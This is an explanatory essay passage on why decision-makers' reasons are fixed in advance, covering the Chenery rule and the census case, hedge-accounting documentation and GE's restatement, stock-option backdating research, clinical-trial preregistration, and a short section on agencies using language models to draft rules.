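The Secretary of Commerce's decision to add the census question failed in the U.S. Supreme Court because his stated voting-rights reason seemed contrived. He gave that reason when he announced the question in 2018, so it would have satisfied the timing rule. The Court also found his choice reasonable on the evidence. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, but the Court held that he was entitled to consider this uncertain and accept the risk.

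The Court kept its ruling narrow. An official may arrive in office with a policy in mind, look for legal support for it, and have political motives he does not mention. None of this makes his stated reason a pretext, provided that it had some part in the decision. In the census case, the Commerce Secretary gave only the voting-rights explanation, and the evidence suggested that it had played an insignificant part in his decision.

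The Secretary's later account helped to show that his first was inaccurate, so a rule that simply preferred the earlier statement would have chosen the less accurate one. Soon after the lawsuits began, he filed a supplementary memo revealing that he had been considering the citizenship question for some time, and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers used this memo to obtain internal documents, which showed that Commerce staff had contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request, and that the Justice Department had then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

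Justice Thomas replied that a Justice Department official had drafted the letter and five other lawyers there had reviewed it. At most, he wrote, the evidence showed that the Secretary had additional, unstated reasons. He also observed that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

Such cases are rare mainly because courts avoid asking what officials were thinking. This practice comes from a long dispute over fees the Secretary of Agriculture set for livestock traders in Kansas City. In the first *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence. The traders later questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had read and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In the fourth *Morgan* decision (1941), the Court said he should never have been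 questioned this way. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect.

Under the two rulings, an official must consider the evidence, but a challenger can seldom find out whether he did. Courts justify the restriction on questioning officials by the respect they owe another branch of government, and they presume that officials have done their work properly. The experiments on how people explain their own choices suggest another justification. An official questioned two years later can offer only a post hoc account, which may be sincere but wrong.

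Courts make an exception when the official gave no reasons at the time, as in Overton Park, or when a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. In the census case, the trial judge allowed the challengers to gather more evidence on the second ground. The Supreme Court thought he had done so too early, but that the internal documents later justified most of it. The Secretary never testified, but the records of what he started in his first weeks in office were probably more revealing than his testimony would have been. Courts will have such evidence only if officials keep writing these things down.

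After the ruling, the administration had little time to produce a better explanation before the census forms went to the printers. It dropped the question in July 2019.

### Late reasons in Europe and England

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This covers legislation as well as individual decisions, which is why EU regulations open with long lists of numbered explanations. A court can annul an act for failing to give adequate reasons, and it treats this separately from whether the reasons are correct.

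The EU's Court of Justice takes a position on timing close to *Chenery*. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), it held that a person harmed by a decision should in principle receive the reasons together with the decision. An institution that gave no reasons cannot correct this by explaining itself for the first time in court. The Court said that the person needs the reasons to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and that the judges need them to review the decision. Both needs exist even if nobody suspects the institution of inventing reasons, and a person who learns the reasons only in court has already had to decide whether to bring a challenge without knowing them.

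English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one. Where a statute requires reasons as part of the decision, the approach in *Ermakov* makes it hard to replace them. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court set out how to assess late reasons in other cases. A judge should ask whether they are consistent with the original reasons, whether the whole committee actually decided on that basis, how long they took to appear, and whether somebody may have composed them to support the decision. This test is more flexible than the American rule and deals more directly with whether the late reason is true.

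The larger difference between English and American courts is in what they do after finding an error. Since 2015, English courts have had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error, except in matters of exceptional public interest. English judges must therefore predict what the decision-maker would have done. American courts generally decline to do this because they think it would usurp the agency's choice.

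### Is the rule worth its cost?

The *Chenery* rule treats agencies more strictly than other institutions. American courts uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and appeals courts affirm judgments that lower courts reached for the wrong reasons. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack (2007) attributes the difference to constitutional limits on Congress's power to delegate. He argues that Congress can validly hand power to an agency only if the agency must state its grounds for using that power. Enforcing this requirement keeps the decision with politically accountable people.

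Stack's theory explains well why lawyers may not supply new grounds, but on its own it would not exclude Nielsen's memo, since a Secretary is as accountable as an acting Secretary. Eidelson offers a theory that would in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021). He reads the DACA and census rulings together as efforts to hold an administration politically accountable for its choices. Duke had said, in effect, that the law left her no choice, which shifted the blame for an unpopular decision elsewhere. By the time Nielsen defended it as good policy, the public had reacted to a different explanation. A pretext, as in the census case, evades responsibility more directly. Eidelson was co-counsel for some of the challengers in the DACA case, and he concedes that some objections to this use of judicial review are serious.

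If Eidelson is right, the rule would be worth having even if every late reason were sincere. In the Federalist Society debate, Ronald Levin, a law professor, gave another reason for it. He argued that once a policy is in place, the agency has a stake in it and will offer any rationale that keeps it there. This argument is closer than Eidelson's to the evidence about accountability and commitment.

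*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too categorical. Relying on a late rationale is sometimes sensible, and courts that see this have cheated, which has left the law confused. Since judges created the rule and the Constitution does not require it, they could replace it with a test of reasonableness. Levin suggested, more narrowly, that courts might let an agency's lawyers show that a ground was part of the agency's thinking all along, even if its decision did not state it clearly. That would admit some true reasons that the present rule excludes, but it would also invite the disputes about officials' thinking that the *Morgan* rule exists to prevent.

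In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), a federal regulator had barred a Michigan bank executive from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found that the regulator had made legal errors but upheld the penalties because it thought there was enough evidence for them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Because the regulator had discretion over the penalties, only the regulator could say what it would have done without the errors. The Court recognized an exception where sending a case back to the agency would waste time because the outcome is not in the slightest doubt, for example when the law required the agency to act as it did.

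When a court sends a case back, the agency's second decision often differs from its first. Schuck and Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases that federal appeals courts sent back to agencies. Courts send cases back for other errors too, so this figure doesn't show how many of the changes were due to the need for new reasons. It also leaves out a benefit that Judge Silberman mentioned in the Federalist Society debate, which is that the rule gives agencies an incentive to examine and justify a policy closely before anyone sues.

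Christopher Wright, then the chief lawyer of the Federal Communications Commission, raised a subtler objection at the same debate. Companies often hire new lawyers for an appeal, who write clearer briefs or make points that the agency never heard. When the agency answers with equal clarity, its answer looks like a new reason. This seems unfair, but courts partly remedy it by often refusing to hear arguments that a challenger could have put to the agency and did not. Both sides must then work with what they said at the time. When courts do hear such arguments, an agency should be free to apply its original reason to them. That would count as elaboration under the DACA ruling, though the strict treatment of Nielsen's second reason shows how little room elaboration can leave.

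Sometimes an agency changes its account of what it did. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the department had refused a doctor's request to remove a hospital's adverse report from a national database. The doctor found documents that he believed supported him and asked the department to reconsider. It replied that he was "not eligible" for further review, although its own guidance promised that it would either affirm or revise its decision. In court, the department said that it had examined the new evidence and rejected it. The Fifth Circuit did not accept this explanation. The department may have been telling the truth, but then it had misstated its reason at the time and lost because of that, much like the council in *Ermakov*.

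### When the question is purely one of law

The case for leaving a decision to the agency is weaker when the agency has no choice to make. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), holding that a statute has a single best meaning and that courts must find it. If an agency has adopted the best reading for a bad reason, sending the question back to the agency may achieve nothing.

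The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from a conservative advocacy group, collects recent cases on this point. In the case it is named after, environmental groups challenged a 2020 rule on when a source of air pollution needs a permit to modify its equipment. They argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its freedom under *Chevron* to choose among readings of the statute, so a court could not now uphold the rule as the best reading. The appeals court in Washington thought it "far from certain" that *Chenery* applied, but did not have to decide because it found that the agency had also claimed its reading was the best one when it issued the rule.

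Other judges have disagreed about how far to go. In a case against the lender MoneyLion, one trial judge held that *Chenery* does not limit the arguments a court may consider about what a statute means. Judge Moss was more cautious in a shipping case, noting that only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions, but that a court should still ask whether its reading of the law leaves the agency anything to do.

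An exception for pure questions of law would fit the Court's 1947 reasoning, which concerned decisions that only an agency may make. But it would not cover every decision that rests on a legal mistake. The SEC's first order rested on a mistake about the law, and so, in the Court's view, did the scope of Duke's decision. In both cases, officials would still have had a choice to make under a correct reading of the law, and a court that upheld the result would have had to make that choice for them.

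### Has an agency reasoned if AI wrote the rule?

The discussion so far assumes that an agency's stated reasons at least come from people at the agency. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude of Democracy Forward, a legal organization, question whether an agency can still "show its work" when a language model drafts its rule. They worry little about officials who use a model to summarize documents or find facts, since those officials can check the results. They worry much more about an agency that gives a model the public comments and past rules and asks it to write a new rule, because they think this hands the duty to reason to a system that cannot perform it.

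They propose that courts look harder at an agency's use of AI when Congress has left broad value judgments to the agency, when the model does substantive drafting or analysis, and when the rule affects people's rights or safety. Their example is a policy on where to house pregnant immigrant teenagers who have arrived without their parents. Setting that policy requires weighing restriction against support and speed against careful vetting, and they argue that a model has no experience or convictions from which to do so.

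Part of this argument depends on what models can do, and that part weakens as they improve. The argument also faces a legal difficulty, because agency heads have always signed explanations that their staff wrote, and the *Morgan* rule stops challengers from asking how closely they read them. On a conventional view, a model's text becomes the agency's contemporaneous explanation if the responsible official adopts it when issuing the rule, and a court will judge it like any other.

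The more serious problem is that a model can make a choice without any official noticing. Writing a rule involves many small decisions about which alternatives to discuss and how much weight to give each. If a model makes these decisions and an official approves the finished text, perhaps nobody with authority from Congress exercised the judgment that *Chenery* was meant to protect.

AI drafting could also make neglect harder to detect. The seatbelt and DACA decisions failed because the agencies' explanations omitted an obvious alternative, and the omission was good evidence that nobody had considered it. A model asked to draft Duke's memo would probably have added a competent paragraph on ending the benefits but keeping the protection from deportation. The memo would then have been much harder to challenge, even if Duke had never thought about the alternative. A model can also easily supply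 several independent grounds for a decision, and American courts will often uphold the decision on any one of them if the agency has made clear that that ground alone would have been enough.

To find out what the officials themselves considered, a court would need the instructions they gave the model, its drafts and their edits. Agencies usually leave internal drafts out of the administrative record as confidential deliberation. In the census case, the 12,000 pages of internal material entered the record because the government agreed to include them. Whether prompts belong in the record is unsettled, but they could be important evidence. If someone had kept a prompt asking for the best rationale for a policy already chosen, it would be much the same evidence as the Commerce official's description of his task.

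## Accounting: choices documented before the result is known

American courts mainly want an agency's reasons to come from the officials who had authority to decide. Under accounting standards, the timing of a company's choice matters more, because someone who already knows how a transaction turned out can gain financially from some choices about how to report it. Hedge accounting is the clearest example.

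### A swap that loses 8 million

Suppose a company has borrowed at a floating interest rate, which moves with the market. To protect itself against a rise, it signs an interest-rate swap with a bank. The company pays the bank a fixed rate, and the bank pays the company the floating rate, which the company passes on to its lenders. This fixes the company's total interest cost. Using one contract to offset the risk in another is called hedging.

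The swap has a market value. If rates fall, the company is committed to paying more than the going rate, so the swap loses value. Suppose it loses 8 million in a quarter when the rest of the business earns 50 million. Companies must normally report swaps at their current value and include every change in that value in their profit, so this company would report a profit of 42 million. Yet it is about as well off as it planned to be, because it will also pay its lenders less in later quarters. This quarter's profit does not include those savings.

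Hedge accounting removes this mismatch. If the company has designated the swap as a hedge of its future interest payments, the loss goes into a reserve in shareholders' equity, and this quarter's profit stays at 50 million. The company moves the loss into profit later, as those payments fall due. Under IFRS 9, the international standard, only the part of the loss offset by the change in the hedged payments goes into the reserve. If the expected payments had fallen by only 7 million, the other 1 million of the loss would reduce profit to 49 million.

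Both treatments are legitimate, but a company that could choose between them at the end of each quarter could use them to inflate its profit. Suppose the swap gains 8 million in the first quarter and loses 8 million in the second, the rest of the business earns 50 million in each, and the hedge is perfect:

| Profit, in millions | First quarter (swap gains 8) | Second quarter (swap loses 8) | Total |
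|---|---|---|---|
| Never designated | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Designated from the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Chosen at each quarter end | 58 | 50 | 108 |

The company that chooses at quarter end counts a gain as profit but puts a loss in the reserve. The loss will still reduce profit eventually, but perhaps only after the managers have received their bonuses. If a company has many swaps, each equally likely to gain or lose 8 million, choosing afterwards adds an average of 4 million per swap to the quarter's profit. A lawyer gets the same advantage by testing ten reasons in private and filing the best.

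### What the company must write down at the start

According to the text reproduced in Deloitte's *2.6 Hedge Designation Documentation*, the American rule, ASC 815, requires early documentation because a company could otherwise go back and pick the hedged item, the hedged transaction or the test of effectiveness that produced the result it wanted. When the hedge begins, the company must record which swap it is using, what the swap protects, which risk it covers, and how the company will assess whether the hedge works. IFRS 9 also requires all of this at the start. The American rule requires a separate document for each hedge, so a general hedging policy is not enough.

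A company that hedges a future transaction must describe it precisely enough that anyone can recognize it when it happens. Deloitte gives the rule's own example, in which a company may hedge the first 15,000 units of a product it sells in a three-month period but not the last 15,000, because nobody can tell which units those are until the period ends.

A company could also exploit hindsight by ending a hedge designation once the swap became profitable. IFRS 9 forbids a company to stop hedge accounting while the hedge still qualifies. American rules let a company withdraw a designation, but only for the future, so it cannot reclaim gains already recorded in the reserve.

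Outside auditors check the documents, and the SEC may check them again if the company is listed in the United States. If the company lacks the documents or has not followed them, it loses hedge accounting, and changes in the swap's value go into profit.

### General Electric's floating buckets

In August 2009, General Electric (GE) settled SEC charges over four accounting matters, two of which concerned hedges. It paid a $50 million civil penalty, according to NYU Law's *General Electric Company*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. GE neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC, so the account of what happened is the SEC's, though it quotes extensively from GE's emails.

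GE funded many long-term, fixed-rate loans and leases with commercial paper, which is short-term borrowing that a company keeps renewing, in GE's case every 1 to 270 days. Each renewal could bring a higher rate, so GE bought swaps. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, GE used its hedge documents to sort its expected borrowing into "buckets" by length, such as 8 to 74 days, and matched swaps to each bucket.

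In 2002, GE borrowed less than it had expected in two of these buckets, one in US dollars and one in Australian dollars, so some of its swaps were hedging borrowing that had never taken place. Under the rules, a company with a pattern of such failures could lose hedge accounting for similar transactions. "We've got to fix this," a senior accountant wrote that December.

GE staff first proposed making up the shortfall with borrowing from other buckets. GE's internal and outside auditors rejected this because the hedge documents did not allow it. The staff then found that the standard gave expected transactions an extra 60 days to occur. The extra time fixed the failures in US dollars but not in Australian dollars. In early January 2003, a partner at the outside auditor told GE that even in US dollars it would lose hedge accounting for the part of the swaps whose matching borrowing had come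 late. GE estimated that this would cause an immediate pre-tax charge of about $200 million.

At a meeting late on January 6, GE staff came up with a new reading of the old documents. The limits of each bucket would "float" from one period to the next until the bucket held enough borrowing to match its swaps. GE told its auditors that the fixed limits in the documents were only illustrative, but the SEC said no other document from the time supported this. Under the new method, GE could not tell which borrowing it had hedged until some of the interest payments had occurred, the same defect as hedging the last 15,000 units.

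GE applied the new reading to everything since January 2001 and avoided the charge. On January 17 it announced earnings that exactly matched analysts' revised forecasts. With the charge, it would have missed them by about 1.5 cents a share, its first miss since 1994. The SEC calculated that GE had overstated its net income for the last quarter of 2002 by about $160 million, or 5.4%.

GE wrote its hedge documents at the start, as the rule required, and the SEC did not accuse it of altering them. But GE changed how it interpreted them after learning how large a charge the ordinary reading would produce. On January 7, the day the first calculation showed the size of the charge, an internal auditor wrote that the 60-day solution had been "the one to go with until today". That email is better evidence of why GE changed its method than the arguments the company prepared for its auditors.

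A precise early record is useful only if somebody holds the company to it, which took a long time in GE's case. On January 9, the outside auditor sent GE a list of objections, one of which was that the method did not satisfy the standard. GE adopted the method soon afterwards, and nobody first referred it to the auditor's national office, which advises on difficult questions. The SEC's accounting staff did not reject the method until December 2006, and GE then corrected its accounts for 2001 to 2005.

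### The auditor's own file

Auditors must also keep a record of their own work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit be able to work out from the file alone what the team did and when, what it found and concluded, who did each part of the work, and who reviewed it and when.

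The file must also include any information the auditors found that contradicts their final conclusions on significant issues. If members of the team disagreed about an important question, the file must record the disagreement and how they settled it. American agencies, by contrast, can usually leave such debates out of the administrative record.

Auditors must finish their procedures, and supervisors their reviews, before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file. The PCAOB (2024) shortened this limit from 45 days. The new limit applies to firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024, starting with fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024. It starts a year later for smaller firms, so most will first have to meet it in early 2027, when they audit accounts for 2026. An amended version of the standard, due to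 take effect on December 15, 2026, keeps the 14-day limit.

Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period for assembling the audit file should leave less opportunity to alter it improperly. Board member Christina Ho pointed out that electronic files also take less time to assemble than paper ones did.

Once the file is complete, the firm may not delete anything from it and must keep it for seven years. The firm may add documents, but each must show the date it was added, who prepared it, and why it was added. Later readers can therefore see which explanations were added late and take that into account when judging them.

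If it later appears that the team may have skipped some work, the firm must show with persuasive evidence from outside the file that it did enough. An auditor's spoken explanation is not sufficient on its own, but it may clarify other written evidence. English courts drew a similar line in *Ermakov*, allowing late evidence to clarify a decision but not to change it fundamentally.

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits, and auditors who know which ones it has selected may be tempted to improve the records before inspectors see them. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had altered past audit work after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. A ban on deleting records does little to stop people who know what will be inspected if they also control the file. For the same reason, the case for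 locked logs of what AI systems do depends on keeping the logs out of the systems' reach.

### Choosing the date of a stock option

The GE and KPMG cases show how people get around timing rules, but not how often they do so or whether a stricter deadline would stop them. Stock options offer a fairly direct way to measure both, because share prices are public and the reporting deadline changed on a known date.

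A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares trade at $30 today but traded at $20 three weeks ago, a company can make the option more valuable by backdating it, or falsely recording that it was granted three weeks ago. Each option then has a built-in gain of $10, while the company's accounts show an ordinary grant at the market price. At the time, ordinary grants required no accounting expense and received better tax treatment than openly discounted ones.

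The SEC alleged that the software company Peregrine Systems did this routinely. Its option administrator looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. The SEC said this understated the company's expenses by about $90 million.

*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) provided the first statistical evidence that the practice might be common. It covers 5,977 grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Grants that did not follow a yearly schedule were remarkably well timed. After adjustment for market movements, the company's shares fell by an average of 3% in the 30 trading days before such a grant and rose by almost 4% in the 30 days after.

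Lie found that the part of the price movement due to the market as a whole followed the same pattern. Executives might have produced the pattern in their own share price without false dates, by using what they knew about their companies, but they are unlikely to have known when the whole market would turn. Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in retrospect. He admitted that insiders might have some ability to forecast the market, and that his method could not identify which companies were responsible.

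A change in the law then provided a better test. Before August 29, 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC. After that date, they had to report it within two business days. If executives had been predicting prices, the new deadline should have made little difference, since reporting a grant sooner doesn't make a forecast less accurate. If companies had been picking grant dates in hindsight, most of the pattern should have disappeared.

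The price pattern around option grants largely disappeared at the larger companies that Heron and Lie (2006) could compare before and after the reforms in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* The average fall in the 30 days before a grant shrank from 5.6% to 1.0%, and the average rise in the 30 days after it shrank from 3.7% to 1.0%. The reforms followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which might have made executives more cautious anyway. But caution alone would not explain why the remaining pattern was undetectable when executives reported a grant within one day and strongest when they took four days or more.

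Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how many grants had manipulated dates. For each grant, they subtracted the stock's return in the 20 trading days before it from its return in the 20 days after. If nobody manipulates the dates, about half of these differences should be negative. Suppose that a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated and that all of these have positive differences. Only half of the unmanipulated grants then have negative differences, so the fraction of negative differences is *q* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1 − 2*q*. For example, if 38.5% of the differences are negative, an estimated 23% of the grants were manipulated.

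Across 39,888 grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, the estimate was 13.6%. It was higher for unscheduled grants at the market price, where companies had both the opportunity and the motive:

| Unscheduled grants at the market price | Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 29, 2002 | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| From August 29, 2002 | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| – reported within two business days | 5,002 | 7.0% |
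| – reported late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

The method also counts grants that executives timed in other ways, such as just before good news. These seem to have been rare, because the estimate for grants reported within one day was only 0.3%. Heron and Lie thought their figures were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because they could not always identify the right grant date. They estimated that 29.2% of the companies had manipulated at least one grant.

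*Insider Luck* (Harvard Magazine, 2007) describes an analysis by other researchers that ranked the price on each grant date within its month. Of about 19,000 unscheduled grants to chief executives, 12% fell on the day with the lowest price and 4% on the day with the highest. Chance alone would put roughly 5% on each, since a month has about 21 trading days.

The new deadline therefore cut manipulation by more than half. Late reports made up 23% of the grants after the change, but the estimates imply that they accounted for about 46% of the manipulated ones. Manipulation was nearly as common among these late reports as it had been before the deadline. The other 54% of manipulated grants were reported on time. Manipulation was probably still possible in these cases because two days can be enough to pick a better price when shares move quickly.

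A late report was a useful warning sign for someone checking grant dates, whatever the reason for the delay, but the figures do not prove that lateness caused the manipulation. Some executives were probably just disorganized, while others reported late because their companies had backdated the grant. The share of grants reported on time rose from 66% in the last months of 2002 to 87% in 2005.

Auditors had not prevented the practice. The five largest accounting firms had all audited companies that manipulated grants, and the estimates for their clients before the deadline changed ranged from 17% to 24%. The deadline worked better partly because a report to the SEC carries a date that the company cannot change later. A hedge document normally stays in the company's own files until an auditor asks for it, so it lacks this protection.

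### A real hedge with faulty paperwork

Companies have long complained that the rules on hedge documents put form over substance, because a company with a good hedge can still lose hedge accounting over badly completed documents. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, called the remedy "draconian" because the company must give up hedge accounting for that position and restate its results, rather than just correct the mistake.

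Many of these errors involved the shortcut method, which lets a company assume a hedge is perfect, without testing it regularly, if the swap meets a list of conditions. According to Treasury & Risk's *Tricky Shortcuts* (2007), the American mortgage company Fannie Mae and many others got into trouble by misunderstanding those conditions.

GE did too. It had used the shortcut for swaps that included an upfront fee, which almost certainly disqualified them. In 2003 it stopped the practice but did not correct the accounts for the old swaps. When it restated them in 2005, its reported earnings since 2001 rose by a total of $381 million. The error had made GE's profits look smoother from quarter to quarter, though not larger overall.

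This supports the companies' complaint, since GE had to correct an error that had understated its earnings. But a rule that let companies repair faulty documents after seeing the results would be easy to abuse. They would repair the documents for swaps that had lost money and leave the others alone, and an auditor would have trouble telling whether a company was fixing an honest oversight or choosing the better result. The strict rule avoids that problem by treating both kinds of company alike, though this penalizes the honest ones.

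In 2017, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American standards, relaxed the rule while keeping its purpose. A company must still record at the start what it is hedging and how it will test the hedge. It can finish the first numerical test later, usually by the end of the quarter, but must use the information that applied when the hedge began. A company using the shortcut method can also name a backup method at the start, so that it can keep hedge accounting if the shortcut does not apply.

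Private companies other than financial institutions, and most not-for-profit organizations, have more time. Deloitte gives the example of a piano maker that signs a swap on July 15 and records the swap, the debt and the risk that day. It can postpone the first tests until its annual accounts are ready the following May, provided it uses figures from July 15 and from the end of each quarter since.

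A weakness of this concession is that such a company can also wait until then to choose how it tests the hedge, and choosing a method in hindsight is one of the dangers named in the rule. For certain simple swaps on floating-rate loans, private companies may even delay all the hedge documents until their first annual accounts are ready, by which time they know whether the swap has gained or lost.

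## Preregistration: fixing the hypothesis and analysis before the results

A scientist who picks which result to report after seeing them all has the same advantage as a company that chooses its accounting at the end of the quarter. Researchers who preregister a study give up this advantage by filing their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public registry before they have any results. The registry dates and keeps the original filing, so the researchers do not control the evidence of what they planned, whereas a company controls its own hedge documents.

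### One treatment, many possible results

Doctors can treat severe tremor by focusing ultrasound on a small area deep in the brain. The registry entry for one trial of this treatment listed the severity of complications as its primary outcome, the measure by which readers should mainly judge a trial. The effect on a tremor rating scale over about 12 months was a secondary outcome. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) gives this as an example in which a secondary outcome replaced the original primary outcome and the time of measurement also changed.

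A tremor scale gives researchers many results to choose from. Suppose they could report tremor in the hand, tremor in the whole body, or performance on tasks such as pouring, each after 3, 6 or 12 months. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the treatment did nothing and these nine results were independent, at least one would be significant 37% of the time. In practice the results would be correlated, which lowers the figure, but the researchers could also choose which patients to exclude and which statistical test to run, which raises it.

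Outcome switching means changing which outcomes a trial reports, or how it ranks them, after the trial has begun. It can be honest. A steadier hand may well matter most to patients, and the tremor researchers may have changed their minds before they saw any data. But someone who knew only the final choice would have no reason to ask about the change.

Researchers can also change the prediction. Kerr (1998) called this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first. If the ultrasound helped only patients under 60, the researchers might think of a reason and then write the paper as though they had set out to test it. They would be presenting a post hoc justification as a contemporaneous reason. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* adds two less obvious forms. Researchers may search the literature for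 a hypothesis that fits their results and present it as their starting point, or they may leave out hypotheses that failed.

### From a registry entry to a registered report

Two large registries of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring that trials be registered before they start as a condition for publication. Researchers must state, among other things, what they are testing, who can take part, how many people they need and which outcomes they will measure. They can update their registration, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version.

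An entry that commits researchers to measuring hand tremor after three months still leaves the analysis open. In a preregistered analysis plan, researchers also state their hypotheses, the rules for excluding participants, and the statistical tests they will use. Psychologists and economists often file such plans. Usually nobody reviews the plan when it is filed.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better measure, and if they are satisfied, the journal agrees in principle to publish the study whatever it finds. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers kept to the plan. The researchers therefore have to answer critics before they have committed themselves, which is when accountability improved thinking in the experiments by Tetlock and his colleagues.

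| | What the researchers fix | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Treatment, participants, sample size, main outcomes | Before recruiting the first participant | Journals, often only that an entry exists |
| Analysis plan | Hypotheses, exclusions, statistical tests | Before seeing the data | Reviewers of the finished paper, if they choose to |
| Registered report | All of the above, and the journal's decision to publish | Normally before collecting data | Reviewers, before and after the study |

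### Fewer positive results

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, registration should have made successful trials rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). All of the later trials were registered before their results were published, and none of the earlier ones were.

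The later trials' other results suggest that registration contributed to the drop in the success rate. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that was not the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) might have reported a success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, so a new treatment had less to add. The Institute helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found some other explanations unlikely. For example, the later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo. But they said their design could not show that registration caused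 the decline.

Their data give two more reasons for caution. Judging by when funding began, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most must have registered partway through. That may have been early enough to stop researchers from choosing among finished results, but it would not meet today's rules. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later trials. Researchers cannot easily redefine death, so the later treatments may really have worked less well, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

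Registered reports show an even larger gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Some of this gap must come from journals' preference for positive results, which a registered report removes as a factor. In principle, that preference could explain the whole gap. If 44% of all studies succeeded and journals published every success, they would need to reject about 29 of every 30 failures for successes to make up 96% of published papers. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports reduced selective publication, false positives, or both. Researchers who used registered reports also chose the format themselves, and some may have used it for hypotheses they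 already doubted.

Preregistration has a weaker record without the journal's promise. In 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were larger, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116, but adjusting for size did not reveal a difference in the share of positive results. None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister. The evidence on stock options was stronger in this respect because the new deadline applied to every company at once.

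### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

A registry entry does little good if nobody compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and checked each paper against a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard under which researchers should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any changes. The team counted a declared change as correct reporting.

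Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) had problems in how they reported outcomes. Some of these had problems only in their secondary outcomes, but 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome. The papers reported just over half of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven they received, at least online.

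Some of the editors' replies were weak. The *New England Journal* wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they had no space for every planned outcome, though the papers included unplanned ones. *JAMA* regarded errors in registry entries as mainly a problem for registry operators.

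The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change. The original plan can also be unclear, which is a more awkward problem for outside checkers. For one trial in *Annals*, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

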